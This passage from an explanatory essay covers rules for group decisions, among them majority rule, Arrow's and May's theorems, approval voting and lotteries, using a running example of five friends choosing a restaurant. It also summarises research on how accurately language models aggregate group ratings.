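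The study is fairly good evidence that many Americans, judging such proposals as outsiders, prefer a balanced one to one with a larger total. The phrase "best compromise" may have encouraged this preference, since a proposal that gives one group almost nothing hardly sounds like a compromise. The study can't show that the balanced proposal is right, because a majority's intuition can be mistaken, and Harsanyi would probably say that this one was. But if an assistant always chooses by adding up ratings, some people will probably find its advice unfair and want a reason for it.

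The conflict may be rare. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing collections of moral and social judgements. The rules disagreed in 1.5% of cases in one collection (1,521 of 98,694), 1.0% in another (3 of 291) and 0.7% in the third (89 of 12,600). With random gains, they disagreed in about 17% of cases. The researchers call these figures rough estimates because they depend heavily on how the data are turned into numbers.

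They also gave the health proposals to a 2023 version of GPT-4, now of historical interest. It favoured the product over the sum even more than the human participants did. But in the control cases with gains of 1, 51 and 101 it generally did no better than chance, so it probably wasn't following either rule.

### Language models that do the sums

Newer models can apply a rule to a small group without mistakes, at least when the user names the rule, as in Du's experiments. Each of those cases had only ten ratings, though, and larger groups have many more.

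In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) tested how accurately language models choose for a group as the number of ratings grows. They told four small models which rule to apply and how it works, then gave them ratings from 1,000 invented groups of two, four or eight people, with five to 50 options. Phi4, the largest model, was almost perfect up to 80 ratings. All four got worse from 100 ratings on, and with 50 options Phi4 was right only 57% of the time.

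Across all group sizes, the models applied the least-misery rule correctly in 58% of cases and the highest-total rule in 62%. They did best, at 82%, on the most-pleasure rule, which only requires finding the highest number in the table. The scoring was lenient, because a model needed to name only one of the options tied for first place. Mistral also tended to list more winners than there were, which raised its chance of being marked correct.

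With 200 ratings, Phi4 was right in 53% of cases when the researchers listed the ratings option by option, and in 24% when they listed them person by person. The difference makes sense because both rules depend on everyone's ratings of the same option. Adding three worked examples to the request raised Phi4's accuracy with 50 options from 57% to 85%. Asking it to explain its answer hardly changed its accuracy.

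The models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a user's own machine, so the results don't show how well today's largest models would handle 400 ratings. But there is little reason to rely on a language model for this step, because an ordinary program can add up 400 ratings or find the lowest one without error. The language model is more useful for turning Eli's "I suppose I could eat there" into a rating and asking him whether that rating is right.

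A model's own explanation is also a weak check on how it chose. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, the same researchers also asked the models to explain their recommendations to somebody who knew nothing about recommender systems. The most common explanation was averaging the ratings. Because everyone had rated every option, averaging gives the same order as adding up the ratings, so this explanation roughly fits the three models that came closest to the highest-total rule. But averaging also appeared in about three quarters or more of the explanations from Gemma3, the exception.

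Other explanations were too vague to check. With 25 options, 76% of Llama's explanations referred to popularity without defining it, for example by describing the options as well liked by the group. With 75 options, that share fell to 23%, but 75% of explanations mentioned similarity between people or options. The share of Mistral's explanations that described the chosen list as diverse rose from 11% to 64% over the same range. The options had only labels such as "Item_12", with no names or descriptions, so any diversity was probably in their patterns of ratings.

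The study compared recommendations and explanations from outside, and it can't show what the models actually computed. Members don't need to know that if the assistant gives them numbers they can check. "Thai has the highest total, 35, and the lowest rating is a 4" takes one line, and any of the friends can confirm it from the table. It also tells them that somebody isn't happy with the choice, which "Thai is popular with the group" hides. (If the ratings are private, the assistant should leave out whose 4 it is.)

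In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, the same three researchers tried to choose the rule that best suited each group. They trained a small language model to imitate the judgements of 288 people in an earlier study, who had judged whether recommendations for imaginary groups were fair, whether the members would be satisfied, and whether they would agree. For each new group, the system uses each of six rules to pick a restaurant, has the model judge every pick five times, and recommends the one with the best average.

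The system chose the highest-total rule for six of 16 test groups, a rule under which members take turns picking for four, least misery and most pleasure for two each, and approval voting and a majority rule for one each. Groups in which one person disagreed with everyone else got the highest-total rule or the turn-taking rule, although one might expect the system to use least misery there.

Another 284 people then judged the recommendations on a scale from −3 to 3, without knowing any of the imaginary members.

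| Method | Fairness | Satisfaction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule chosen by the model | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Turn-taking rule | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Highest total | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Most pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The model's choices ranked first for fairness and agreement and second for satisfaction, but the top methods scored close together. For fairness, the overall difference between the methods was not statistically significant. The type of group mattered more. When a group was split into two opposing camps, people judged the model's choices significantly fairer than those of the highest-total rule. Least misery did better than most pleasure on every measure and slightly worse than the highest total. This fits the idea that outsiders dislike a recommendation that ignores someone but don't want the unhappiest member to decide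 everything. The researchers didn't include the Nash product.

Sixteen imaginary groups are a small basis for choosing rules automatically, and the system could take several minutes for each group. It also chooses the rule after it has seen the ratings, so in effect it chooses the restaurant. The five friends could reasonably agree to that beforehand if they all accept that outsiders' ideas of fairness should decide between Thai and pizza.

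## Letting the majority decide

If the friends can't agree whether to add up their ratings or protect the unhappiest member, they can vote on the options instead. Under *majority rule* with two options, the one with more votes wins. Groups often adopt this rule by default, but Risse (2008), in *On the Philosophy of Group Decision Methods I*, finds systematic weaknesses in the standard arguments for it.

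### What May proved

One of those arguments is that majority rule gives everyone an equal say. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, made this precise by proving that majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions. In a vote between Steakhouse and Thai, they would mean the following:

1. **Decisiveness.** The rule gives an answer for every possible set of votes, though the answer may be a tie.
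2. **Anonymity.** It doesn't matter who casts which vote. If Ana and Dev swap votes, the result stays the same.
3. **Neutrality.** The rule favours neither restaurant. If everyone switches sides, the result switches too.
4. **Positive responsiveness.** If Thai is tied or ahead and one person moves towards Thai while nobody else moves, Thai wins outright.

*May's Theorem*, a lecture from the University of Georgia, sketches the proof with seven voters. Three vote for A, three vote for K and one abstains. Suppose a rule picks A. If the six voters all switch sides, neutrality requires K to win. But each option still has three votes, and by anonymity it doesn't matter whose they are, so A must win again. Picking K leads to the same contradiction, so equal votes must produce a tie. If the seventh person now votes for A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner, and A stays ahead if more people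 join its side. The option with more votes therefore always wins.

The theorem doesn't show that a group should want these conditions. *Political Equality* (Christiano, 1990) defends anonymity and neutrality as forms of equality. Anonymity clearly is one, because it gives no person's vote extra weight. Neutrality is less obvious, since it protects options rather than people. Requiring unanimity violates neutrality, because one vote is enough to keep the status quo and everybody's vote is needed to change it. But this doesn't obviously treat members unequally, since anyone might happen to like the status quo. Christiano's more plausible answer is that members also propose changes, and a rule that makes change difficult disadvantages the people who propose it.

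A group can require a special majority without favouring the status quo if neither option can win without, for example, four votes out of five. The drawback is that such rules often give no verdict, according to *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2006). Under this rule, the five friends would rank Thai above Pizza and Pizza above Vegan, each by 4 to 1, but they couldn't rank Steakhouse against any other option.

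Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, points out that the theorem covers only choices between two options and only rules that don't involve chance. He also notes that May himself saw that a group might give up neutrality to make its constitutional rights hard to repeal.

### Getting your way 11 times out of 16

Majority rule also overrules the fewest people. If the friends choose Steakhouse over Thai, they overrule two people, Dev and Eli, while choosing Thai would overrule three. In 1969 the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor extended this argument from one decision to many. Their result, now called the Rae–Taylor theorem, is about someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which proposals will come up. If each member is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, independently of the others, majority rule gives that person the best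 chance of getting the result they want.

| Votes needed to pass a proposal | Chance that a member gets the result they want |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 11/16, or 69% |
| 4 of 5 | 10/16, or 62.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 17/32, or 53% |

Under majority rule, Ana gets her way if at least two of the other four agree with her, which happens in 11 of the 16 equally likely combinations of their votes. Under unanimity, she can block every proposal she opposes, but a proposal she supports passes only one time in 16. If she is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, she gets her way under unanimity with probability 17/32, the average of 1 and 1/16.

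This is a good argument for majority rule in a new group whose members don't know how they will divide. But it assumes that every defeat is equally bad and that all members are equally likely to be defeated.

### When there is a right answer

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, gave an argument based on accuracy. Suppose a group of *n* people, where *n* is odd, has to judge whether a statement is true. Each person has the same probability *p* of being right, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

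Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. If each of the five friends has a 60% chance of being right, the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, so the majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 such people it is right about 98% of the time. Condorcet's *jury theorem* states that this probability approaches 1 as the group grows, provided that *p* is above one half. Below one half the effect reverses, and five people who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time.

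Prasad (2019), in *Rational group decision-making*, adds that voters have to report their judgements honestly, and shows how the theorem fails when they aren't independent. In his example, a class of three-year-olds has to decide when to cross a road, and they all adopt the opinion of a four-year-old bully. Condorcet wanted people to vote by post because he thought meetings led them to form parties and stop thinking for themselves. The friends would have the same problem if they voted on whether the Thai kitchen was still open after all five had looked at the same outdated website. Their five votes would be no more reliable than one. (They should phone the restaurant instead.)

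The theorem applies only to questions with a right answer, and "Which dinner do you want?" isn't one. Voters can also easily end up answering different questions. Times Higher Education reports that philosophers at Birkbeck College in London spent two years discussing how to decide whether to ban smoking in their common room, then voted 25 to 23. Some had voted for what they personally preferred, some for the public good, and some for what they thought the majority wanted. A total that combines answers to different questions isn't good evidence about any of them. A helper should therefore ask either "Which dinner would you enjoy most?" or "Which would be best for the five of us?", and make sure everyone answers the same question.

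### Dev's 0 and Eli's 1

When Steakhouse beats Thai by 3 votes to 2, Ana, Ben and Chloe gain three points each, nine in all, while Dev loses ten and Eli loses three, thirteen in all. Critics of majority rule object that it ignores how strongly people feel, so a majority with a mild preference can impose something a minority can hardly bear.

In this example, however, the objection supports only Thai as an alternative. Compared with Pizza, Steakhouse gives the majority 12 more points and Dev and Eli 11 fewer. Someone who cares about strength of feeling and takes the ratings at face value should prefer Thai to Steakhouse, but Steakhouse to Pizza. The case for Pizza depends on giving extra weight to the people who are worst off, or on the fact that Dev and Eli refuse to go to the steakhouse.

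Defenders of majority rule since James Mill have argued that it approximates the highest-total rule when both sides feel about equally strongly, because the larger side then has more to gain in total. Equal strength of feeling is often a reasonable guess in an election with millions of voters, but in a group of five, one person's 0 can easily make it wrong, and the helper can ask how strongly each member feels.

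In *The Moral Weight of a Democratic Majority*, Rosebury argues instead that citizens in a majority have the same moral standing as everyone else, so a majority has some moral weight, though not necessarily decisive weight. If the group chooses pizza for Eli's sake, Ana, Ben and Chloe each give up four points, and their disappointment shouldn't count for less because three people share it.

So a vote is fair when the members have roughly equal stakes in the outcome. If the helper knows that someone would find one option very unpleasant, it should tell the group before the vote, without naming the person. Ana might well vote for Thai if she knew that someone would have a miserable evening at the steak restaurant.

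### Pizza every week

MacIver (2016) describes nine friends who regularly meet for dinner. Five really like pizza and four really like barbecue, so if they vote each time, they will always eat pizza. Saunders uses the same numbers to argue that equal votes don't always give people equal influence. If five of nine people always vote together, the other four get what they want only when the five want it too, and their votes never make a difference.

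The Rae–Taylor theorem doesn't help these four, because it assumes that votes are independent and theirs are not. Saunders also questions the claim that majority rule maximizes the number of people who get their way. He imagines a group that splits five to three in the same way on eight decisions. Majority rule gives each member of the majority eight wins and the minority none, for a total of 40. If the group divided the decisions in proportion to numbers, each member of the majority would get five wins and each member of the minority three. The total would be only 34, but all eight people would sometimes get their way.

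The usual defence of majority rule is that majorities shift. Someone who loses the vote on dinner may win the vote on the film, and a person who expects to win more often than not has a reason to accept the rule. Saunders agrees that majority rule is fair in those conditions. But the defence doesn't apply to people who, like the barbecue lovers, know before every vote that they will lose.

Requiring a larger majority may make things worse. If the nine friends eat pizza unless six of them vote for something else, the barbecue lovers have to win over two people instead of one. As the political scientist Anthony McGann argued, such requirements protect the status quo, which may not be what a given minority wants. In a group that meets every week, taking turns would help more.

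Any group that relies on voting needs the losers to go along with the result. Otherwise, the four friends who never get barbecue may stop coming. Novak (2014), in *Majority Rule*, finds that researchers have paid too little attention to why losers go along.

### Smoke and music in a railway carriage

The philosopher Brian Barry described five people in a train compartment who have to decide whether to allow smoking. In Christiano's version of the example, they choose between letting anyone smoke and letting no one smoke. Each passenger has one vote, and three votes decide. Majority rule seems natural here, partly because there are only two options. If somebody suggested allowing smoking for half the journey, there would be three options, and May's theorem would no longer apply.

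Christiano adds a second question, whether to play the radio. Suppose the passengers are the five friends, with these wishes:

| Passengers | Smoking | Radio | Which matters more to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Against | For | The radio |
| Chloe | For | Against | Smoking |
| Dev and Eli | Against | Against | Both: smoke with music is their last choice |

If the friends vote on each question separately, they ban smoking by 4 to 1 and the radio by 3 to 2. But Ana and Ben would put up with smoke to have music, and Chloe would put up with music to smoke. If the group instead votes between "smoke and music" and "neither", "smoke and music" wins by 3 to 2. The friends' wishes are the same in both cases, but the results are opposite on both questions.

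The combined vote takes account of what matters most to Ana, Ben and Chloe, and it shows how voters can sometimes express strong feelings by trading one issue for another. But it gives Dev and Eli the outcome they each ranked last. It also would not end the argument, because a majority of 4 to 1 would rather have music without smoke, and a majority of 3 to 2 would rather have neither than music alone.

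Splitting a question into parts can change the answer even when nobody trades. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon describes seven judges deciding whether to promote a candidate to a position that requires someone young and trilingual. Four judges think she is young and four think she is trilingual, but only two think she is both. She gets the job if the judges vote on each requirement separately, but loses by 5 to 2 if they vote on whether she is suitable.

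The wording of a question can also change how people vote. Brookings' *Is Popular Rule Possible?* describes how a substantial majority of Americans appeared to support more spending on "assistance to the poor", while the same programmes seemed deeply unpopular when the question called them "welfare". An assistant that writes the poll can therefore influence the result, even if it counts the votes correctly. It should show the group the exact question before the vote and let anyone propose another option or ask for a combined vote.

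### Voting in circles

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are choosing what to do after dinner.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Film | Bowling | Karaoke |
| Ben | Bowling | Karaoke | Film |
| Chloe | Karaoke | Film | Bowling |

Ana and Chloe prefer the film to bowling, Ana and Ben prefer bowling to karaoke, and Ben and Chloe prefer karaoke to the film. In this example of *Condorcet's paradox*, each option loses to another by 2 to 1, so there is no majority winner, even though each person's own ranking is consistent.

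The group could vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third. The film beats bowling, bowling beats karaoke, and karaoke beats the film, so the option that enters last always wins. If they start with the film and bowling, for example, the film wins and then loses to karaoke. Whoever sets the order therefore picks the winner. Christiano notes that legislative committees often vote in this way and bring in the status quo last. If no proposal can beat all the others, the status quo usually survives.

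The four dinners don't produce a circle. From most meat to least, they are Steakhouse, Thai, Pizza and Vegan, and in that order each friend's ratings fall steadily on either side of a favourite. Preferences like these are called *single-peaked*. *May's theorem in one dimension* proves that majority rule gives a consistent ranking when everyone has such preferences, nobody is indifferent between options and the number of voters is odd. Under these conditions, majority rule is also the only rule that does so while treating all voters equally, treating all options equally and respecting unanimous preferences.

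With single-peaked preferences, the middle voter's favourite wins. Some people defend majority rule because this seems to favour compromises between the extremes. But three of the five friends have their peak at the steakhouse, so the middle voter is one of those three, and the winner is at one end of the line. Saunders adds that many preferences aren't single-peaked. For example, someone might want to spend either nothing on a project or enough to do it properly, and like a half-sized budget least.

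### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid such circles. In full, his theorem says that if there are at least three options and two or more members, but not infinitely many, no rule for turning the members' rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

1. **Any rankings.** The rule works however the members rank the options, even if they disagree in the way Ana, Ben and Chloe do about the rest of their evening.
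2. **A consistent result.** If the group ranks the film above bowling and bowling above karaoke, it ranks the film above karaoke. Ties are allowed.
3. **Unanimity.** If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. **Independence.** The group's order of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. Prasad gives an example of a group that violates this: housemates choose chocolate ice cream over vanilla, then hear that there is also strawberry, and switch to vanilla.
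5. **No dictator.** There is no member whose preferences the group always follows, whatever the others want.

May's theorem explains part of the result. Independence requires the group to settle each pair of options separately. If the rule also treats members and options alike and responds to every vote, it has to use majority rule for each pair, and majority rule can produce cycles. Arrow showed that giving up equal treatment doesn't solve the problem, because every rule that meets the first four conditions has a dictator.

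A rule can avoid both circles and dictators if it does not satisfy independence. The *Borda count* gives each dinner three points for every first place on a member's list, two for every second place and one for every third. Thai gets 10 points, Steakhouse 9, Pizza 7 and Vegan 4, so Thai wins. If the pizzeria and the vegan restaurant close, each member has only one point to give, and Steakhouse beats Thai by 3 to 2, even though nobody has changed their mind about those two.

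Under the theorem, no rule meets all five conditions for *every* possible set of rankings, but the five friends can still choose a restaurant without a dictator. Majority rule works for their rankings, putting Steakhouse first, followed by Thai, Pizza and Vegan. They could use the Borda count if they accept that closing a restaurant they weren't going to choose might change the result. They could also use ratings, which the theorem doesn't cover, but they would then have to decide whether Dev's points are worth as much as Ana's. They need only a winner, not a complete ranking of the four restaurants, although a circle would still be a problem. Because of the theorem, the helper can't promise that its method will satisfy all five conditions whatever the friends want.

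### What most people can live with

Prasad argues that people have misunderstood majority rule since about the 1950s by equating it with what a majority *prefers*. He thinks it should mean what a majority *consents* to. In his example, two of three friends prefer pepperoni pizza but would be happy with cheese, and the third will eat only cheese. All three therefore consent to cheese, even though a majority prefers pepperoni.

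Approval voting follows this idea by picking the option that the most members accept. With the cut-off at 5, Steakhouse gets 3 approvals, Thai 4, Pizza 5 and Vegan 2, so Pizza wins, although it would lose a majority vote against either Steakhouse or Thai. If the pizzeria is closed, Thai beats Steakhouse by 4 approvals to 3. If overruling people means giving them a dinner they refuse, choosing Thai overrules only Eli, while choosing Steakhouse would overrule both Dev and Eli. The argument that a group should overrule as few people as possible therefore supports approval voting if the people overruled are those who refuse the chosen option, and majority rule if they are those who would have preferred the other option.

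Approval counts can't form a circle, because they are numbers that the helper can put in order. Adding an option doesn't change the counts for the others, as long as the members keep the same standards. Prasad therefore claims that the main arguments for majority rule with two options, including May's theorem, extend to approval voting with several.

The two interpretations can produce very different results. Prasad compares the last two polls of Republican voters before Donald Trump secured the party's presidential nomination in 2016. Trump came first in both when voters named their favourite, but when they named every candidate they would be willing to support, he came last of four in one poll and tied for last of three in the other.

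The weak point of approval voting is that the result depends on where people draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable. If the five friends approved only dinners they rated 7 or more, Thai would get 4 approvals, Steakhouse 3, Vegan 1 and Pizza none. People may also move their line when the list changes. Ana, who rated Pizza 6, might approve it until Steakhouse is added to the list. Approval voting also ignores preferences among acceptable options, so it wouldn't register that four of the five friends prefer Thai to pizza. It is probably the better kind of vote when the group most wants to avoid a dinner that somebody can't accept. If everyone could accept every option, the group would learn more from a vote on preferences.

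### Averaging moral views for driverless cars

An automated system may have to make many decisions that people cannot vote on one by one. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people what a driverless car with failed brakes should do when it can save only one of two groups. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu and colleagues used about 18 million answers from 1.3 million people to estimate how much weight each person gave to features of the victims, then averaged those weights across the population. The car would score each outcome using the average weights and choose the higher-scoring one.

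Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how often a minority would get its way under this kind of averaging. Their model has two groups, a majority and a minority that makes up a share α of the population. Everyone in a group has the same preferences, represented by an arrow of length 1 whose direction shows how much the group cares about each feature. If the two arrows point in nearly the same direction, the groups agree about most cases. The model assumes that people report their arrows directly and that the cases the car encounters are spread evenly in all directions.

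The car follows an average arrow that lies between those of the two groups. If the groups' arrows are at an angle φ to each other and the average is at an angle ψ to the majority's, the minority wins a fraction ψ/φ of the cases on which the groups disagree. Geometry gives

tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).

If the minority makes up 30% of the population and everyone is honest, it wins 28% of the disputed cases when the arrows are 60 degrees apart, 26% at 90 degrees, 21% at 120 and 13% at 150. The minority always gets less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

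An honest minority still does better under averaging than under a separate majority vote on each case, because in this model the majority would win every vote. The advantage disappears if people report strategically, because whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that puts the average exactly on its own true arrow. With a minority of 30% and arrows 90 degrees apart, the majority only has to shift its report about 25 degrees away from the minority's, and the share of disputes the minority wins falls from 26% to zero.

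Feffer and colleagues prove that the minority wins none of the disputes in any stable outcome, meaning one in which neither group could do better by changing only its own report (a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium). Such an outcome exists only if the angle between the groups' true arrows is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), which is about 155° for a minority of 30%. If the arrows are further apart than that, at least one group always has a reason to change its report. Feffer and colleagues also argue informally that the members of a group don't need to conspire, as long as they know how large the groups are and which way the average points.

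Real populations don't consist of two groups whose members all agree, and few people answering questions about driverless cars would know how to exploit the averaging. The result for honest reports is therefore more worrying in practice, because it requires no manipulation. In a small experiment with real answers from the Moral Machine data, *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) found that a single model trained on all of them performed much like approval voting, which suggests that it leaned towards the most common opinions.

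Feffer and colleagues also consider replacing the average with a median for each feature. In their model, this gives people no reason to misreport their preferences, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Following the preferences of one person picked at random would also remove the reason to misreport, and it would give a minority of 30% a 30% chance of having the car follow its views.

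## Drawing lots

Chloe has gone home early, and the Thai restaurant and the pizzeria have closed. Ana and Ben want the steakhouse, while Dev and Eli want the vegan restaurant, so the vote is tied 2 to 2. Each restaurant is acceptable to two of the four, so approval voting also ties. The steakhouse has the higher total rating, 21 to 20, but nobody's ratings are accurate to one point. The vegan restaurant would have won if Dev had rated it 7 instead of 5.

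The least-misery rule does separate the two, picking the vegan restaurant, whose lowest rating is Ana's 2, over the steakhouse, whose lowest is Dev's 0. But this relies on a two-point difference between Ana's scale and Dev's, and Ana and Ben have little reason to agree to the rule now that they can see which restaurant it picks. The friends could toss a coin instead of arguing until the restaurants close.

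### Why a fixed rule has to take sides

No rule can settle such a tie without chance and still be impartial both between the people and between the restaurants. This follows from the contradiction behind May's theorem in the last section, which arises even with only two people. Suppose Ana wants the steakhouse, Eli wants the vegan restaurant, and a rule picks one of the restaurants. If Ana and Eli swap preferences, anonymity requires the rule to pick the same restaurant again, but neutrality requires it to pick the other.

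The argument works for any group that splits evenly. May's theorem avoids the problem by letting a rule declare a tie, but the friends would still have to choose where to eat. The same problem arises when majority preferences form a circle. In the last section, Ana, Ben and Chloe ranked a film, bowling and karaoke so that each activity lost to another by majority vote. If we replace the film with bowling, bowling with karaoke and karaoke with the film in every ranking, Ana's ranking turns into Ben's, Ben's into Chloe's and Chloe's into Ana's. The group still has the same three rankings, so by anonymity the winner stays the same, but by neutrality it has to change.

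The proof does not rule out a coin toss, which gives each restaurant a chance of one half. Those chances stay the same if Ana and Eli exchange wishes.

### Who gains from a tie-breaker

Groups often break ties without a coin, and each method has its own beneficiaries.

| Tie-breaker | Who benefits |
|---|---|
| The first suggestion wins | Quick and confident people |
| Alphabetical order | Here Ana and Ben, since "Steakhouse" comes before "Vegan" |
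| The oldest member decides | The same person every time |
| The group goes where it went last time | Whoever won last time |
| A coin | Nobody, before it lands |

Taking the first option on a list is not neutral, because whoever wrote the list determined which option came first. The order can also affect an assistant that tries to ignore it. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect of an item's position on a model's answers is often worse in languages other than English. Qwen3-30B-MoE performed almost equally well across positions in English, but its performance varied noticeably in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish.

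A helper might instead look for one more reason to choose a restaurant, such as that the steakhouse is two minutes nearer. Jølstad and Gustavsson (2023), in *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting*, oppose such arguments in health care. In the dinner example, if the two-minute difference matters, the friends should have counted it when they rated the restaurants, and if it doesn't, it is a poor reason to disappoint Dev and Eli. A helper who looks for another reason after seeing the tie can also usually find one for either side.

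In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished *choosing*, or selecting an option for a reason that favours it, from *picking*, or selecting one without a reason to prefer it. A shopper picks one of several identical tins of soup. The friends' tie is similar, because the group as a whole has no better reason for one restaurant than for the other. But each member has a preference, so if the helper simply names the steakhouse, Eli can ask why. "No reason" is a weak answer unless the helper can show that it had none, which it can do by tossing a coin.

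### One life or five

Some philosophers think that fairness can require a group to draw lots even when one side is larger, not just to break ties, which are rare.

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines someone with a limited supply of a life-saving drug. One man, David, needs all of it to survive, and five other people need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would flip a coin, so that each of the six has an equal chance of surviving. He argues that each person who dies loses their own life and nobody suffers five deaths, so there is no sum of losses to weigh against David's. (He describes what he would do himself, and readers disagree about whether he thinks everyone else should do the same.)

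One objection is that the coin saves three people on average instead of five. Taurek can answer that this assumes the number of people saved matters in itself, which he denies. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed an objection that doesn't start by adding up lives. If David has only one rival for the drug, tossing a coin seems right. Now four more people turn up who need the drug and could share it with the rival. If the rescuer still tosses the coin, these four don't change what the rescuer does, although each of their lives matters as much as the rival's, which was enough to balance David's. Taurek could reply that each newcomer does count, because each gets the same chance as David. But the rescuer would have given the rival's side that chance without the newcomers.

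A rescuer has other options besides always saving the five or always tossing a coin. In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor argues that the numbers do matter, but that this doesn't mean a rescuer must always save the greater number.

Taurek's argument doesn't apply well to the five friends, because his six people all stand to lose the same thing. If all five friends have to choose between the steakhouse and the Thai restaurant, Dev would lose ten points at the steakhouse, and nobody would lose more than three at the Thai restaurant. Someone who refuses to add up losses across people could still choose Thai without flipping a coin, to spare Dev the largest single loss.

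### Does a chance count for anything?

John Broome gives a different reason for drawing lots, based on claims. Someone has a claim to a good if others owe it to them, not merely if it would be useful for them to have it. Broome thinks fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he asks when fairness requires choosing at random among people who want a good when there isn't enough for everyone, and argues that a utilitarian approach can't answer this adequately.

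Suppose two patients have equal claims to one dose of medicine. Giving it to neither would waste it but treat them equally, and *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that this would be perfectly fair. A lottery uses the medicine and gives each patient an equal chance of it, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for satisfying the claim. The lottery is therefore less fair than giving the medicine to neither, but fairer than giving it to one of them without a lottery. The helper has to weigh that fairness against the good that other choices would do, so a lottery may be right even if one patient would benefit slightly more.

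A chance of getting a good may not be a substitute for the good itself. A patient who loses the draw gets no medicine, just like a patient the doctor never considered. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, allows that a lottery can contribute to fairness, but argues that this contribution can never outweigh fairness in the outcome. If we treat equal ratings as a fair outcome, this matters in the dinner example when the pizzeria is open. Broome's approach lets a helper weigh the fairness of a draw between the friends' favourites against the fairness of Pizza, which gives everyone a 6. On Lazenby's view, Pizza is always fairer than the draw, and lots are only for choosing between equally fair outcomes.

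The economist Peter Diamond used a similar case in 1967 against Harsanyi's argument for choosing the option with the highest average. Suppose Ana and Eli each rate their own favourite 10 and the other's 0. The helper can either choose Ana's favourite every time or toss a coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always Ana's favourite | Ana 10, Eli 0 | Ana 10, Eli 0 |
| Toss a coin | Ana 10, Eli 0 | Ana 0, Eli 10 |

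The total is 10 in every cell, so Harsanyi's rule treats the two policies as equally good. Diamond thought the coin was clearly better, because it gives Eli a fair chance. He therefore had to reject a principle Harsanyi relied on, that two policies are equally good if their results are equally good however the coin lands.

Diamond's view seems to lead to endless tossing. Once the coin has landed on heads, the helper can give Ana her favourite or toss again, and a second toss would give Eli a fair chance too. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina answered with a story about a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of two children gets a treat. The loser demands another toss, arguing that the mother prefers tossing to giving the treat to one child outright. The mother refuses because the child has already had a chance. That seems right, but it means a helper can't judge an outcome without knowing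 how the group reached it. Harsanyi's defenders can accept this too. If Eli minds not getting a chance, his rating for Ana's favourite should be lower when she gets it automatically, and the coin then has the higher expected total under Harsanyi's own rule.

### Drawing one of six names

A rescuer who thinks a coin toss gives David too high a chance can use a *weighted lottery*. In one version, the rescuer puts all six names in a hat, draws one, and saves that person along with everyone who can share the drug with them.

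| Method | David's chance | Chance of each of the five | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Draw one of six names | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4⅓ |

Critics argue that if the numbers matter enough to give the five a much better chance than David, they may matter enough to justify saving the five without a lottery. A defender can answer that the 5/6 chance isn't arbitrary, because each of the six has the same chance of having their name drawn. The five do better only because saving one of them saves the others too.

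The draw also loses surprisingly few lives on average. With *n* people against one, it saves an average of (*n*² + 1)/(*n* + 1) people, so the average loss compared with always saving the *n* is less than one life. But with a thousand people against David, all thousand die if his name is drawn, and a rescuer who cares especially about avoiding disasters will refuse to draw.

### Drawing one of five friends

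The same method applied to dinner is a *random dictatorship*, in which the helper draws one member at random and chooses that member's favourite restaurant. With the full group and all four restaurants open, Steakhouse has a 3/5 chance, Thai and Vegan have 1/5 each, and Pizza has none, as given in the first section.

The helper calculates the draw's value to Ana by multiplying her rating of each dinner by the chance that it is drawn, then adding the results: 10 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 7.8.

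| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eli | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 30.0 |
| Thai | 7 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 35 |
| Pizza | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |

All five friends have the same chance of deciding, but they don't benefit equally. Ana, Ben and Chloe share a favourite, so each of them gets it if any of the three is drawn. Dev and Eli do better with the draw than with a certain dinner at the steakhouse, where they would get 0 and 1. However, the draw always picks a dinner that at least one friend refuses, even though all five accept Pizza.

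Nobody gains by naming a false favourite under this method, an advantage that a later section discusses. But the method ignores voters' preferences below their first choice. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024) point out in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* that voters have no reason to name a good compromise, even if it is everybody's second choice.

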